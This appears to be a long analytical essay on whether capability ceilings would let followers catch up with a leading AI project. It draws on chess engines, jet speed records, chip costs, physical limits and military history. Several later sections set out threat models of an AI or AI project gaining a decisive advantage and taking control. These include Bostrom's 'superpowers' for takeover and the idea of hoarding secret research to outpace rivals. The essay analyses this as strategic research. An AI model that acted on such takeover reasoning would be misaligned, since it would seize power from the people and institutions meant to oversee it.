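In the main engine tournament, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), draws became more common and then less common. The first final, in the winter of 2010–11, had 23 draws in 40 games, and by 2015 there were 89 in 100. The organisers say they have to bias the openings more as the engines get stronger, or the draw rate would "soar to unacceptable levels". They took some of the openings for the 2025 final from Pohl's unbalanced collection (Chessdom, *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book*, 2025). The 2026 final had 36 draws in 100 games, and Stockfish won it by 41 games to 23. Stockfish has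 won 12 finals in a row.

Stockfish has also kept improving by its developers' measure. They report gains over the previous version of up to 50 Elo points for Stockfish 16, 46 for Stockfish 17, 46 for Stockfish 18 and 44 for Stockfish 19. The choice of openings probably helped keep these gains steady. The project had switched its routine testing to an unbalanced set, which Pohl, in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, expected to cut the draw rate from around 90% to around 50%.

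So a leader close to the ceiling can still reliably beat its followers if the contest is long or starts from an unstable position. Tournament organisers have to create such positions deliberately, but a leader trying to overpower its rivals could look for them, and followers would have to defend every unstable position they had.

### Aircraft speed

The record for the fastest jet aircraft is a good example of a long plateau, because an international federation has certified the speeds. These are some of the main steps:

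| Date | Aircraft | Country | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Britain | 1,822 |
| May 1958 | F-104A | United States | 2,260 |
| October 1959 | Ye-66 | Soviet Union | 2,388 |
| November 1961 | F4H-1F | United States | 2,585 |
| July 1962 | Ye-166 | Soviet Union | 2,681 |
| May 1965 | YF-12A | United States | 3,332 |
| July 1976 | SR-71A | United States | 3,530 |

While the world airspeed record was rising quickly, the Soviet Union beat the 1958 American record within 17 months and the 1961 American record within eight. Then the United States raised the record by 24%, and the Soviet Union never took it back. The record rose only 6% over the next 11 years, and nobody has broken it in the 50 years since.

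The best certified average speed for the Soviet MiG-25 family was about 2,980 km/h, set in 1967 around a 500-kilometre circuit. The American record of 1965 was set on a different kind of course, but the comparison suggests a gap of about 10%. The two countries' speeds had converged in relative terms, but the Soviet Union was already two years behind, and neither it nor its successor states have matched the American record in the more than 60 years since it was set. The plateau had made the leader's margin small without bringing the follower up to the leader's level.

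Physics accounts for much of the plateau. At three times the speed of sound, the air heats an aircraft's skin so much that ordinary aluminium alloys lose their strength, and Lockheed had to build the SR-71 mostly from titanium. Governments also stopped paying for more speed. Better anti-aircraft missiles made fast, high-flying bombers less attractive, and ballistic missiles could deliver the same weapons much faster. The Soviet Union might have closed the remaining 10% gap if it had been worth the money.

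The United States used its small lead in speed for spying. The SR-71 flew reconnaissance missions for more than 20 years, and no enemy ever shot one down, though its altitude and jamming equipment also helped. The lead never came close to giving the United States control over its rival.

### When rising costs drive followers out

The chip industry illustrates the main objection to the catch-up argument. If each step near a limit costs more than the last, the leader slows down, but a poorer follower may have to stop. GlobalFoundries, then one of the few companies still close to the leading edge, abandoned its 7-nanometre process in August 2018 because of the cost. TSMC's most advanced factories now cost around $20 billion each.

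A simple model shows when this matters more than the leader's slowing. Suppose a company takes the next step only if the step is worth at least as much to it as it costs. From one step to the next, the cost rises by a factor $h$ and the value by a smaller factor $v$. A step is worth $V_L$ to the leader and $V_F$ to the follower, perhaps because the leader has more customers. After the follower gives up, the leader continues alone for

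$$n = \frac{\ln(V_L/V_F)}{\ln(h/v)}$$

further steps, and then it also stops. If each step is worth four times as much to the leader, costs double every time and the value stays constant, the leader takes two steps alone.

How much those steps widen the lead depends on where the companies are on the curve. If each step still doubles capability, the leader permanently gains an extra factor of four. If each step adds only 15%, as might happen near a ceiling, the leader gains about 32%. Rising costs therefore outweigh the leader's slowdown if followers run out of money while still far below the ceiling. If followers can keep going until the steps are small, they lose much less ground by dropping out.

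The formula also implies that if costs rise more steeply, followers drop out sooner, but the leader stops sooner too and so takes fewer steps alone. The model leaves out the customers a leader gains when a rival quits. Those customers would let the leader go further, much as extra income pays for more hardware in *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

Copying works in the follower's favour. In the example, if the follower could take each step for a quarter of the leader's cost, it would stay in the race exactly as long as the leader. This is roughly what happens in chess. Small improvements take a lot of computing to find, because an improvement half as large takes about four times as many test games to detect. Volunteers have donated more than 20,900 years of processor time to run over 10 billion games for the chess engine Stockfish. New engines still keep getting close to the top because their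 developers can read Stockfish's code without having to run any of those games.

Governments can also keep a follower going when it would otherwise fail in the market. Intel warned in 2025 that it might abandon its 14A process if it couldn't find a major outside customer. The US government bought about a tenth of the company that August, and by July 2026 Intel had committed to mass production (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). Such support raises the value of the next step to the follower. A state that feared domination by a rival's AI would presumably value the next step very highly, so its progress would more likely be limited by the supply of chips than by its willingness to pay.

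### Who finds the next curve

A leader can also escape convergence by moving to a new S-curve, but in these technologies outsiders often made that move first. In December 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws. Stockfish's supporters objected to the match conditions, but Leela Chess Zero, an open project based on the same approach, won the engine championship in 2019 and again in early 2020.

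Stockfish's developers then adopted a small neural network of a type first used for shogi, or Japanese chess. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the network added about 130 Elo points to version 12, nearly three times the gain of a typical recent version. Stockfish had been close to losing its lead for good, but because the important ideas were public, it was back in front on the new curve within three years of AlphaZero's match.

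The Soviet Union was well behind the United States in long-range bombers, which gave it a strong reason to try a different technology. In August 1957 it became the first country to successfully test an intercontinental ballistic missile, about 15 months before the United States flew one of its own over the full distance. But introducing a new technology doesn't guarantee keeping the lead in it. Sood and Tellis point out that Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays, while Samsung became the market leader.

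Followers did better in these cases than they would in a calculation that assumes the leader always jumps to the next curve first. How far this carries over to self-improving AI depends on why the old leaders were slow. Christensen's disk-drive makers had capable engineers, but their existing customers didn't want smaller drives, so management put the money elsewhere. A leading AI project could make a similar mistake by giving all its computing power to an approach that still seems to be working. However, the outsiders in these cases had researchers about as good as the leader's. A follower with much weaker AI researchers would be less likely to find the next curve first, and if the leader kept its methods secret, the follower couldn't adopt them afterwards as Stockfish did.

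## How far away are the ceilings?

The ceiling on *performance* at one task can be near while the ceiling on *inputs*, meaning effective compute, is far away. The best chess programs are so close to perfect play that extra computing power gains them little in ordinary games, yet the world's supply of computing power could still grow enormously. Conversely, a project might use up every possible improvement in chips and software and still be far from the best possible method of designing drugs.

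Once a leader reaches a ceiling on effective compute, followers can gain on it at every task. A performance ceiling lets them catch up only at the task it applies to, and the leader can spend its surplus compute on other tasks. There are also tasks where large increases in effective compute improve performance only slightly. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a leader with a trillion times the follower's effective compute can handle problems with only about 40 more items.

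### How much further inputs could grow

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the room left for progress in software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought calls it a rough research note. It doesn't account for regulation or other human constraints.

The software estimate starts with a training run of $10^{29}$ operations, the size projected for GPT-6 if it were as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. A human brain performs something like $10^{24}$ operations while a person grows up and learns. If each operation in the AI is as useful as one in the brain, the AI needs 100,000 times as many to learn the same amount, so software efficiency can still improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

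But brains are unlikely to be the best possible learners. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and they could learn more in that time from better material. Evolution searched blindly and worked within biological constraints. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that this leaves room for another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of improvement. That makes 9 to 15 in total, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12.

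For chips, the estimate relies on *Landauer's limit*, the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules per erasure, so one joule is enough for about $3\times10^{20}$ erasures. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one must erase at least 8 bits. Forethought assumes 10, which gives a maximum of $3\times10^{19}$ operations per joule. Current chips perform about $10^{13}$ operations per joule, so their efficiency could improve about three-million-fold, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 6.

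Chip production depends on energy. Data centres use 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10% to 20% of that. Forethought supposes that AI's share of all electricity could rise a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30%, and that solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture another 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase the energy available to AI by a little over 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add about 9 more.

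| Input | Step | Orders of magnitude | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | From the projected training run to a human lifetime of learning | 5 | A projection and a rough estimate of the brain's computing |
| Software | Better data and algorithms than the brain's | 4 to 10 | Opinions gathered in interviews |
| Chips | Improvements to current technology | 2 | An engineering estimate by Epoch AI |
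| Chips | From there to Landauer's limit | about 4 | A physical law and an assumption about bits erased |
| Production | A larger share of electricity for AI | 2 | A measured share and a guess at its maximum |
| Production | Solar power on Earth | 3.5 | Measured sunlight and an assumption about how much people could collect |
| Production | All of the Sun's output | 9 | Measured sunlight, with no known way to collect it |

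Software alone therefore has room to improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, software and chip technology together by 18, and all three by 23 on Earth or 32 with all the Sun's energy. Estimates put recent software progress at threefold to tenfold a year. At that pace, 12 orders of magnitude would take 12 to 25 years.

The software figure matters most for a fast takeoff, and nobody has measured any part of it. In a comment on the paper with Houlden, Davidson explains that the estimates of the gains beyond brain level came from various people's guesses, which others then reviewed. Davidson calls these limits "especially speculative" and agrees that the range should be much wider. The first step, reaching brain level, is also uncertain. Estimates of the brain's computing power commonly range over about four orders of magnitude, so the 5 could easily be 3 or 7.

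The comparison with a human lifetime may also make the brain look more efficient than it is. In the discussion under the sceptical post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, suggests that evolution may have pre-programmed the brain, much as developers pretrain a model before fine-tuning it. A child's learning would then be only the last stage, which takes little computation. But whatever evolution passes on has to fit into a genome that holds less than a gigabyte, and an AI project could use an equally compact starting point if it found one. The objection is therefore more a reason to expect a long and expensive search for better software than a reason to lower the ceiling.

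Landauer's limit is much firmer, but the number of bits erased per operation is uncertain. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has several hundred logic gates, most of which discard information. With 300 erasures per operation, the room for improvement falls from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 5. *Reversible computing*, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit. Current technology has only about 2 orders of magnitude left, so most of the chip estimate depends on devices that nobody has built.

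The production ceiling is hardly a forecast, since humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts and 3,000 times that would be more than half of the sunlight that reaches the ground. Unlike the other two ceilings, it can be lower for followers than for the leader, because energy and land that the leader takes are no longer available to anyone else. Every project can approach the same limit on chip efficiency, but a follower that matched the leader's technology exactly could still have a far lower production ceiling because it controls less sunlight.

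### How far a software explosion might run

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much progress self-improvement would produce before it ran down. They think a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three and ten years of progress are gains of three and ten orders of magnitude. In most of their scenarios, the first year's gains therefore fall well short of the 12-order limit.

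One reason is that they let $r$, the returns to software research, fall as software approaches its limit, where it must be zero. How it falls makes a large difference to the leader. A simple assumption is that $r$ drops by the same amount with every order of magnitude. On fixed hardware, and ignoring duplicated effort, the research equation then gives

$$\frac{d\ln g}{d\ln A} = 1 - \frac{1}{r(A)}$$

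where $A$ is the level of software and $g$ its growth rate. Suppose $r$ starts at 1.5 and reaches zero after 12 orders, and the leader's software initially improves tenfold every two months:

| Orders of magnitude gained | $r$ | Growth rate relative to the start | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 3 months |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 5 months |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 10 months |
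| 9 | 0.4 | 0.008 | nearly 7 years |

The leader stops accelerating a third of the way to the limit and has practically stalled by three or four orders of magnitude below it. A ceiling can therefore slow a leader that never gets near it. A follower six months behind on the same path is back within about a factor of two of the leader after 16 months, when both are still several thousand times below the limit.

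But this also shows how large the lead can become first. When the follower begins at month six, the leader's software is already about 20 million times as efficient as it was at the start. Growing hardware would carry both projects further than the table suggests. If $r$ stayed high until just below the limit and then collapsed, the leader would accelerate for most of the way there. Nobody has evidence about how $r$ would decline, because no AI project has been through that decline.

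### Are algorithms and hardware nearly exhausted?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) doubts that AI could sustain rapid growth over anything like this distance. Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires extraordinary growth, so its defenders need strong evidence for it, and that the evidence they have offered is weak. Thorstad doesn't say that physics rules out such growth.

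Part of the case comes from fishing-out in fields far from AI. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over 40 approved medicines in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that AIs doing research would face the same depletion, because it comes from the problems and not from whoever works on them. This is right, but like the record of Moore's law, these examples don't show whether $r$ would be above or below 1. They also reveal little about how far away a ceiling is, since medicines became harder to find while most diseases were still incurable.

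A more direct argument is that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

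The chess and Go results depend on the unit of measurement. Every 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in odds. Weather forecasting is a better example for Thorstad, because its diminishing returns come from the atmosphere itself.

Thorstad's question about transistors also applies to Forethought. A gain of 12 orders of magnitude in effective compute is not the same gain in intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure. But much of the compute gain can be understood without measuring intelligence, because a leader could use it to run more copies of the same AI researcher, and copies are easy to count.

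Thorstad also suggests that people have worked on algorithms for so long that the best possible ones may already be in sight. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* uses sorting as an example. Bubble sort, from 1956, needs about 500 billion comparisons to put a million items in order. Quicksort, invented three years later, needs about 28 million on average, an improvement of more than four orders of magnitude. Later methods improved on this only slightly, because it has been proved that no method that works by comparing items can average fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons.

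Most algorithms that have stopped improving have no such proof to explain why. Eth and Davidson report on a survey that grouped algorithms into classes by the kind of problem they solve. On large datasets, nearly half of the classes had barely improved over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled in less than a year on average. A class that stopped improving may have reached its limit, or people may have missed the next idea.

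Methods for training AI have so far improved like the fast quarter. Language models doubled in training efficiency about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In particular domains, individual techniques applied after a model's main training often improved it as much as five times the training compute would have, and occasionally as much as a hundred times. Reaching 12 orders of magnitude would take about 17 fivefold gains that all work together. That seems a lot to expect from the techniques anyone could list today, but the record shows no sign of a ceiling.

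Thorstad and Forethought disagree less about hardware than they seem to. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more densely makes chips overheat, and that new factories cost billions. Forethought accepts that current technology has only a couple of orders of magnitude of improvement left. The other four in its estimate come from approaches that would have to replace ordinary transistors. If that replacement takes decades, the limit of current technology is the hardware ceiling that matters to a leader during a takeoff.

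### Why human intelligence is probably not near the top

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* puts the ceiling much lower, at roughly the level of a very intelligent person who can keep all of human knowledge in mind. If that were right, followers would have a good chance of catching up, because the leader would reach the ceiling soon after its AI took over the research and would have little time to build a lead.

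In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers allowed that the laws of physics and the principles of computation might limit intelligence, but saw little reason to expect humans to be close to the limit. As Thorstad recounts, Chalmers considered a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Eth and Davidson similarly argue that humans were the first species on Earth able to do science, and that the first species to pass a threshold is unlikely to be the best possible one.

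In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence about returns to intelligence. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet humans can do vastly more. Natural selection kept favouring larger brains over millions of years, even though they use a lot of energy. If extra intelligence had stopped being useful somewhere between the chimpanzee and human levels, brains should have stopped growing at that point.

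Yudkowsky's comparison probably exaggerates the effect of brains alone, because people also build on what earlier generations wrote down. A person raised without that knowledge would not get to the moon. But AI systems can use the same knowledge, so this doesn't put the limit any closer to human level.

The brain also has restrictions that computers lack. One reply to the sceptical post points out that neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, and that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. These are good reasons to expect room above human level, but they don't show how much room there is or how quickly a project could move through it. Chalmers's argument about speed was weaker. He claimed that any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad objects that Chalmers supported this with a single comparison,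 between Alan Turing and an average person. Turing was working at the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas.

The clearest evidence against a ceiling near human level now comes from mathematics. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released an AI proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that within days both Anthropic and OpenAI had proved a conjecture open since the 1970s. Human mathematicians had been unable to prove even the original Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. An AI that could only recombine existing knowledge might have managed some of this, but the ceiling must be higher than what the best human could do with a good library.

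### Floors that mathematicians can prove

Mathematics also sets limits, because some calculations need a minimum number of steps no matter who does them. Two results from late 2026 show that a supposed limit can turn out to be wrong, and that overturning it may bring little extra speed.

The *Fourier transform* splits a signal into its component frequencies. Medical scanners, phones and audio software use it. For $n$ samples, the standard fast method takes a number of steps proportional to $n\log n$, and for about 60 years nobody found a method whose number of steps grew more slowly.

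Multiplying large numbers is a closely related problem. Fast methods treat each number's digits as a signal, transform both signals, multiply the results point by point, transform back and then carry the digits. People once thought that long multiplication, which takes about $n^2$ steps, was the best possible method. *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026) reports that a 23-year-old disproved this in 1960. In 2019, Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* confirmed a 1971 conjecture that $n\log n$ steps are enough. Many people believed that no method could do better, but CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers* pointed out that nobody had proved it.

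It wasn't the floor. In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated methods for both problems that take fewer than $n\log n$ steps. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, gives the new running time for the Fourier transform as

$$O\!\left(n(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-13}$$

The saving is a factor of $(\log n)^{\varepsilon}$. For a million samples, the saving is about three parts in ten trillion. Even if the logarithm were as large as the number of atoms in the observable universe, it would be about two billionths of one percent. These figures ignore the constant factors, which are enormous. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the result but expected the ideas behind it to lead to useful things eventually.

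A much larger improvement followed on 24 November, along with a proof of how much improvement is possible. Both results concern *linear circuits*, in which every gate multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds them (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform needs at least about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ gates, and that barely more are enough. The saving over the FFT is therefore at most a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is between four and five for a signal of a million samples and only between five and six for a billion.

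Even this is too generous for a real computer. The count leaves out moving data in and out of memory, which takes up most of the time, and the new method's constants are unknown and may be huge. Maier expects scanners and software libraries to keep the old one. The supposed floor was wrong, but people had been within an order of magnitude of the real one since 1965. (The proof doesn't give a floor for multiplying whole numbers, so that one is still open.)

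In *What AI math is like* (2026), Vitalik Buterin describes most of the new AI-found algorithms as "galactic", meaning they outperform other algorithms only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Human mathematicians produce galactic algorithms too. According to *Integer multiplication in nlogn time* (2019), Harvey and van der Hoeven's estimates applied only to numbers with at least $2^{1729^{12}}$ digits.

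Matrix multiplication matters more for AI, since it makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Multiplying two $n$ by $n$ matrices the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications, and many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, puts the minimum for a given $n$ at $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method.

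So the floor leaves room for a 2,000-fold saving at that size, although nobody knows whether a practical method could achieve much of it. The best earlier floor, about $2.5n^2$, was 250 million, half as high. The theorem overturned a famous conjecture, but it has made very little difference to how much a company could hope to gain on the matrices it actually uses.

Floors like these apply to a fixed calculation. They don't establish how many matrix multiplications it takes to train an AI that can do research, or whether training needs exact matrix multiplication at all. Most of Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude would have to come from learning the same things with far fewer operations, and nobody has proved a limit on that reduction. The mathematics supports Thorstad's suspicion about well-studied components, but it doesn't settle where the ceiling on the whole system is.

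### Limits on what anyone can know

Better reasoning can't extract information that the data doesn't contain. The constant 1.7 in Gundlach and colleagues' formula for prediction loss is a limit of this kind, since a model can't reliably predict which of several sensible words a writer will choose next. But the limit depends on the model's inputs. A model that also had the writer's notes would make fewer mistakes, so a project can sometimes raise an informational ceiling by collecting more data. Access to data can then matter as much as intelligence, and a follower with better data might have a higher ceiling than the leader.

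Chaos makes collecting data much less rewarding. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If $\delta$ is the initial error, $\tau$ the time it takes to double, and $\Delta$ the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays useful for

$$T = \tau\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a forecast by only 20 days. The real atmosphere is harder to predict because errors at small scales grow faster, and meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting daily weather at about two weeks. A leader with unlimited computing power but the same instruments as everyone else would have the same measurement error $\delta$.

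*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* applies this to conflict, arguing that even an AI a thousand times as intelligent as people couldn't predict its enemies, and that its power would therefore level off. That follows only if power requires long forecasts. Some fighter aircraft are unstable by design, and their computers keep them flying by correcting course many times a second, without predicting turbulence minutes ahead. A leader that observes and reacts faster than its rivals could likewise do well in a situation neither side can foresee. Chaos would still make elaborate plans unreliable, which is a serious problem for a project that gets only one attempt at disabling its rivals.

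Some facts also take time to discover. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. The leader can choose better trials and run thousands at once, but it can't shorten the wait. Simulation helps only where people already know the rules. A program can learn Go by playing itself because the simulated game is the real game, but a simulated human body is only as accurate as the biology used to build it.

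This affects some capabilities far more than others. Mathematics needs no outside experiments, which is one reason AI has advanced so quickly there. Computers can also check the results. Much of AI research is similar, since most of its experiments run on chips and go faster as software improves. Progress is slower in medicine, materials and the study of human institutions.

Where progress is limited by how long experiments take, a leader that starts a five-year trial six months before its followers gets the answer only six months before them, however much faster it thinks. If it publishes the result, its followers get the answer without running the trial. If it keeps the result secret, they have to wait for their own trials to finish, but they don't fall further behind while they wait.

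## How much capability would be decisive?

A leader with many orders of magnitude still to climb can win before it reaches the ceiling, once it is capable enough to overpower its rivals. A "decisive" lead can mean either that the leader has reached a *level* at which it can defeat anyone below that level, or that it is ahead by a large enough *margin*, wherever on the curve the two projects are. The catch-up argument is much stronger if decisiveness depends on the margin.

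### A level or a margin

Let $A_L$ be the leader's capability and $A_F$ the follower's. On the threshold view, the leader has a decisive strategic advantage when

$$A_L \ge T > A_F$$

where $T$ is the decisive threshold. On the relative view, it has one when

$$\frac{A_L}{A_F} \ge R$$

where $R$ is the margin it needs. Nuclear weapons come close to the threshold view. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had them, and better tanks were no protection against them. Tank battles fit the relative view, since a tank's chances depend on what the other side is driving.

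The catch-up argument is strongest on the relative view with a shared ceiling $K$. Once a follower's capability exceeds $K/R$, it can never again be decisively behind, because the leader cannot exceed $K$. If the required margin is tenfold, a follower is safe once it passes a tenth of the ceiling. On the threshold view, the ceiling protects followers only if the threshold is close to it. Otherwise, the leader is alone above the threshold for exactly as long as the time lag between them, and a shrinking capability gap does not shorten that lag.

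The S-curve from earlier, on which both projects climb 12 orders of magnitude, shows how much depends on the margin. The table gives the length of time for which the leader would have a decisive advantage:

| What the leader needs | Six-month lag | Three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| To pass a fixed level before the follower | 6 months | 3 months |
| To be 2 times ahead | 3.7 years | 2.9 years |
| To be 10 times ahead | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
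| To be 100 times ahead | 1.3 years | never |
| To be 1,000 times ahead | never | never |

So the relative view isn't always more favorable to the follower. The leader has years to use a tenfold margin if that is enough, but it never reaches a thousandfold margin on this curve.

Whether decisive capability is a fixed level or a margin over the follower depends on whether the follower's own AI helps it resist. OpenAI's safety rules, for example, define a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. What counts as hardened changes over time, so this level is less fixed than it sounds. If a follower's AI finds and repairs the flaws first, the leader needs a better AI to get in.

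Even a clear monopoly may not be decisive. In Katja Grace's reading group, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few atom bombs. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. This reader added that such an attack might have led the Soviets to overrun the rest of Europe.

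### Bostrom's case for a low threshold

Bostrom argues in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* that a fairly modest set of abilities could be enough for an AI to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary of the chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help it do so: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. The AI wouldn't need all six at the start, because if it was good enough at AI research it could build the others. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so this threshold depends on how far the AI is ahead of everyone else.

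The other part is about a level of capability, the *wise-singleton sustainability threshold*. A *singleton* is a power with no opponents and no internal conflicts, and Bostrom calls it *wise* if it is patient and careful about threats to its existence. A set of capabilities passes the threshold if a wise singleton that had it could go on to take over much of the accessible universe. Bostrom thinks the threshold is low enough that human intelligence already passes it, as do some skill sets that are strong in only a few narrow areas. His reason is that a singleton with plenty of time and no enemies can develop whatever it lacks.

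But the definition leaves out opponents, who are the main difficulty in a race. If Bostrom is right, humanity passed the threshold long ago. Yet no state has taken over the world, because other states would fight back. So we can't use the threshold to work out how capable a leader must be to win. It does suggest that a leader that had already removed its opponents could make its position permanent while still far below the ceiling.

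The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the link between intelligence and power that the chapter depends on. Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, points to the enormous power that humans gained from a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared brought no such power. A superintelligent AI might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no great power over the other.

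Davis's point is stronger evidence against the view that power rises smoothly with intelligence than against the threshold view. For hundreds of millions of years, bigger brains brought little power, and then something, perhaps language and the ability to accumulate knowledge, brought a great deal. Nobody knows whether there is another threshold like that above human level. If there isn't, an AI's advantage would come from doing what people do, but faster and in more copies, and a follower could respond by running copies of its own.

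### What historical leads suggest

In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo uses military history to estimate how large a lead would be decisive. He imagines giving countries Elo ratings, like those of chess players, for their ability to win wars. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier, which would give it about a 90% chance of winning a war against that world. His example is Germany in 1939 against the whole world of about 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were also obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived.

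A country 30 years ahead of the rest could therefore have taken over the world, though no country has had such a lead. If AI makes progress 10 times as fast, a three-year lead should have the same effect, and at 100 times, a lead of about four months should. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive advantage even in such a gradual transition.

The project could use everything that others published while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it would have access to more ideas than anyone else without having to out-research the rest of the world. Kokotajlo thought it could keep this up for a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed another four years to build a bomb. DeepMind was losing around a billion dollars a year without having to sell its best work to survive. Britain tried and failed to stop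 its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo argues that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project.

Some of the numbers are too high. In Kokotajlo's scenario, spying, sales and leaks cut a one-year lead to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the usual speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years of progress. Reaching 30 years would take a 60-fold speed-up. A German army sent back to 1910 would also have had trouble finding fuel and spare parts.

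Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly equal in numbers to the coalition, and had had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

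The 1991 Gulf War shows how easily a better-equipped army can win a battle, but the coalition stopped well short of Baghdad. When the United States took the city in 2003, it beat the Iraqi army in weeks and then spent years fighting insurgents. A leader that wanted to control its rivals, not just defeat them, might need a larger margin than the Gulf War suggests.

### The step Kokotajlo withdrew

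In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo restates the argument as a series of steps and withdraws the claim that a project could easily keep its lead for several years, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the world finds 100 ideas a year before AI speeds up research, a 30-year lead is 3,000 ideas and a three-year lead is 300.

After a tenfold speed-up, the world finds 1,000 ideas a year and needs only three years to find 3,000, as the original essay said. But the project still has only 300 ideas, so it is as far short of 3,000 as it was before, and it has to increase its hoard tenfold to keep a three-year lead. Kokotajlo now thinks this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century, at least for a project that produces only a small part of the world's research.

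Kokotajlo still believes a 30-year lead would have been enough, and that leads of between a few months and three years are reasonably common. The hoard can also grow if the project does much of the research itself. If it makes 30% of all discoveries, keeps them secret, and nobody else rediscovers them, then at the tenfold speed it adds 300 ideas a year and needs nine years to reach 3,000. At a hundredfold speed it adds 3,000 a year and gets there in 11 months. Kokotajlo thinks a 30% share of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage.

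This changes the question from how fast AI progress is to how concentrated it is. Kokotajlo says in the comments that the correction leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely research is spread, the harder it is for anyone to get decisively ahead. He still expects a decisive lead to be more likely than in the past, because the ways secrets leak will probably not speed up as much as the technology.

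Near a ceiling, the same reasoning favours followers even more. The leader still needs 3,000 ideas that its rivals lack, so if only 2,000 useful ideas remain beyond the followers' level, it can't get that far ahead however long it works. This restates the relative view's conclusion in terms of ideas.

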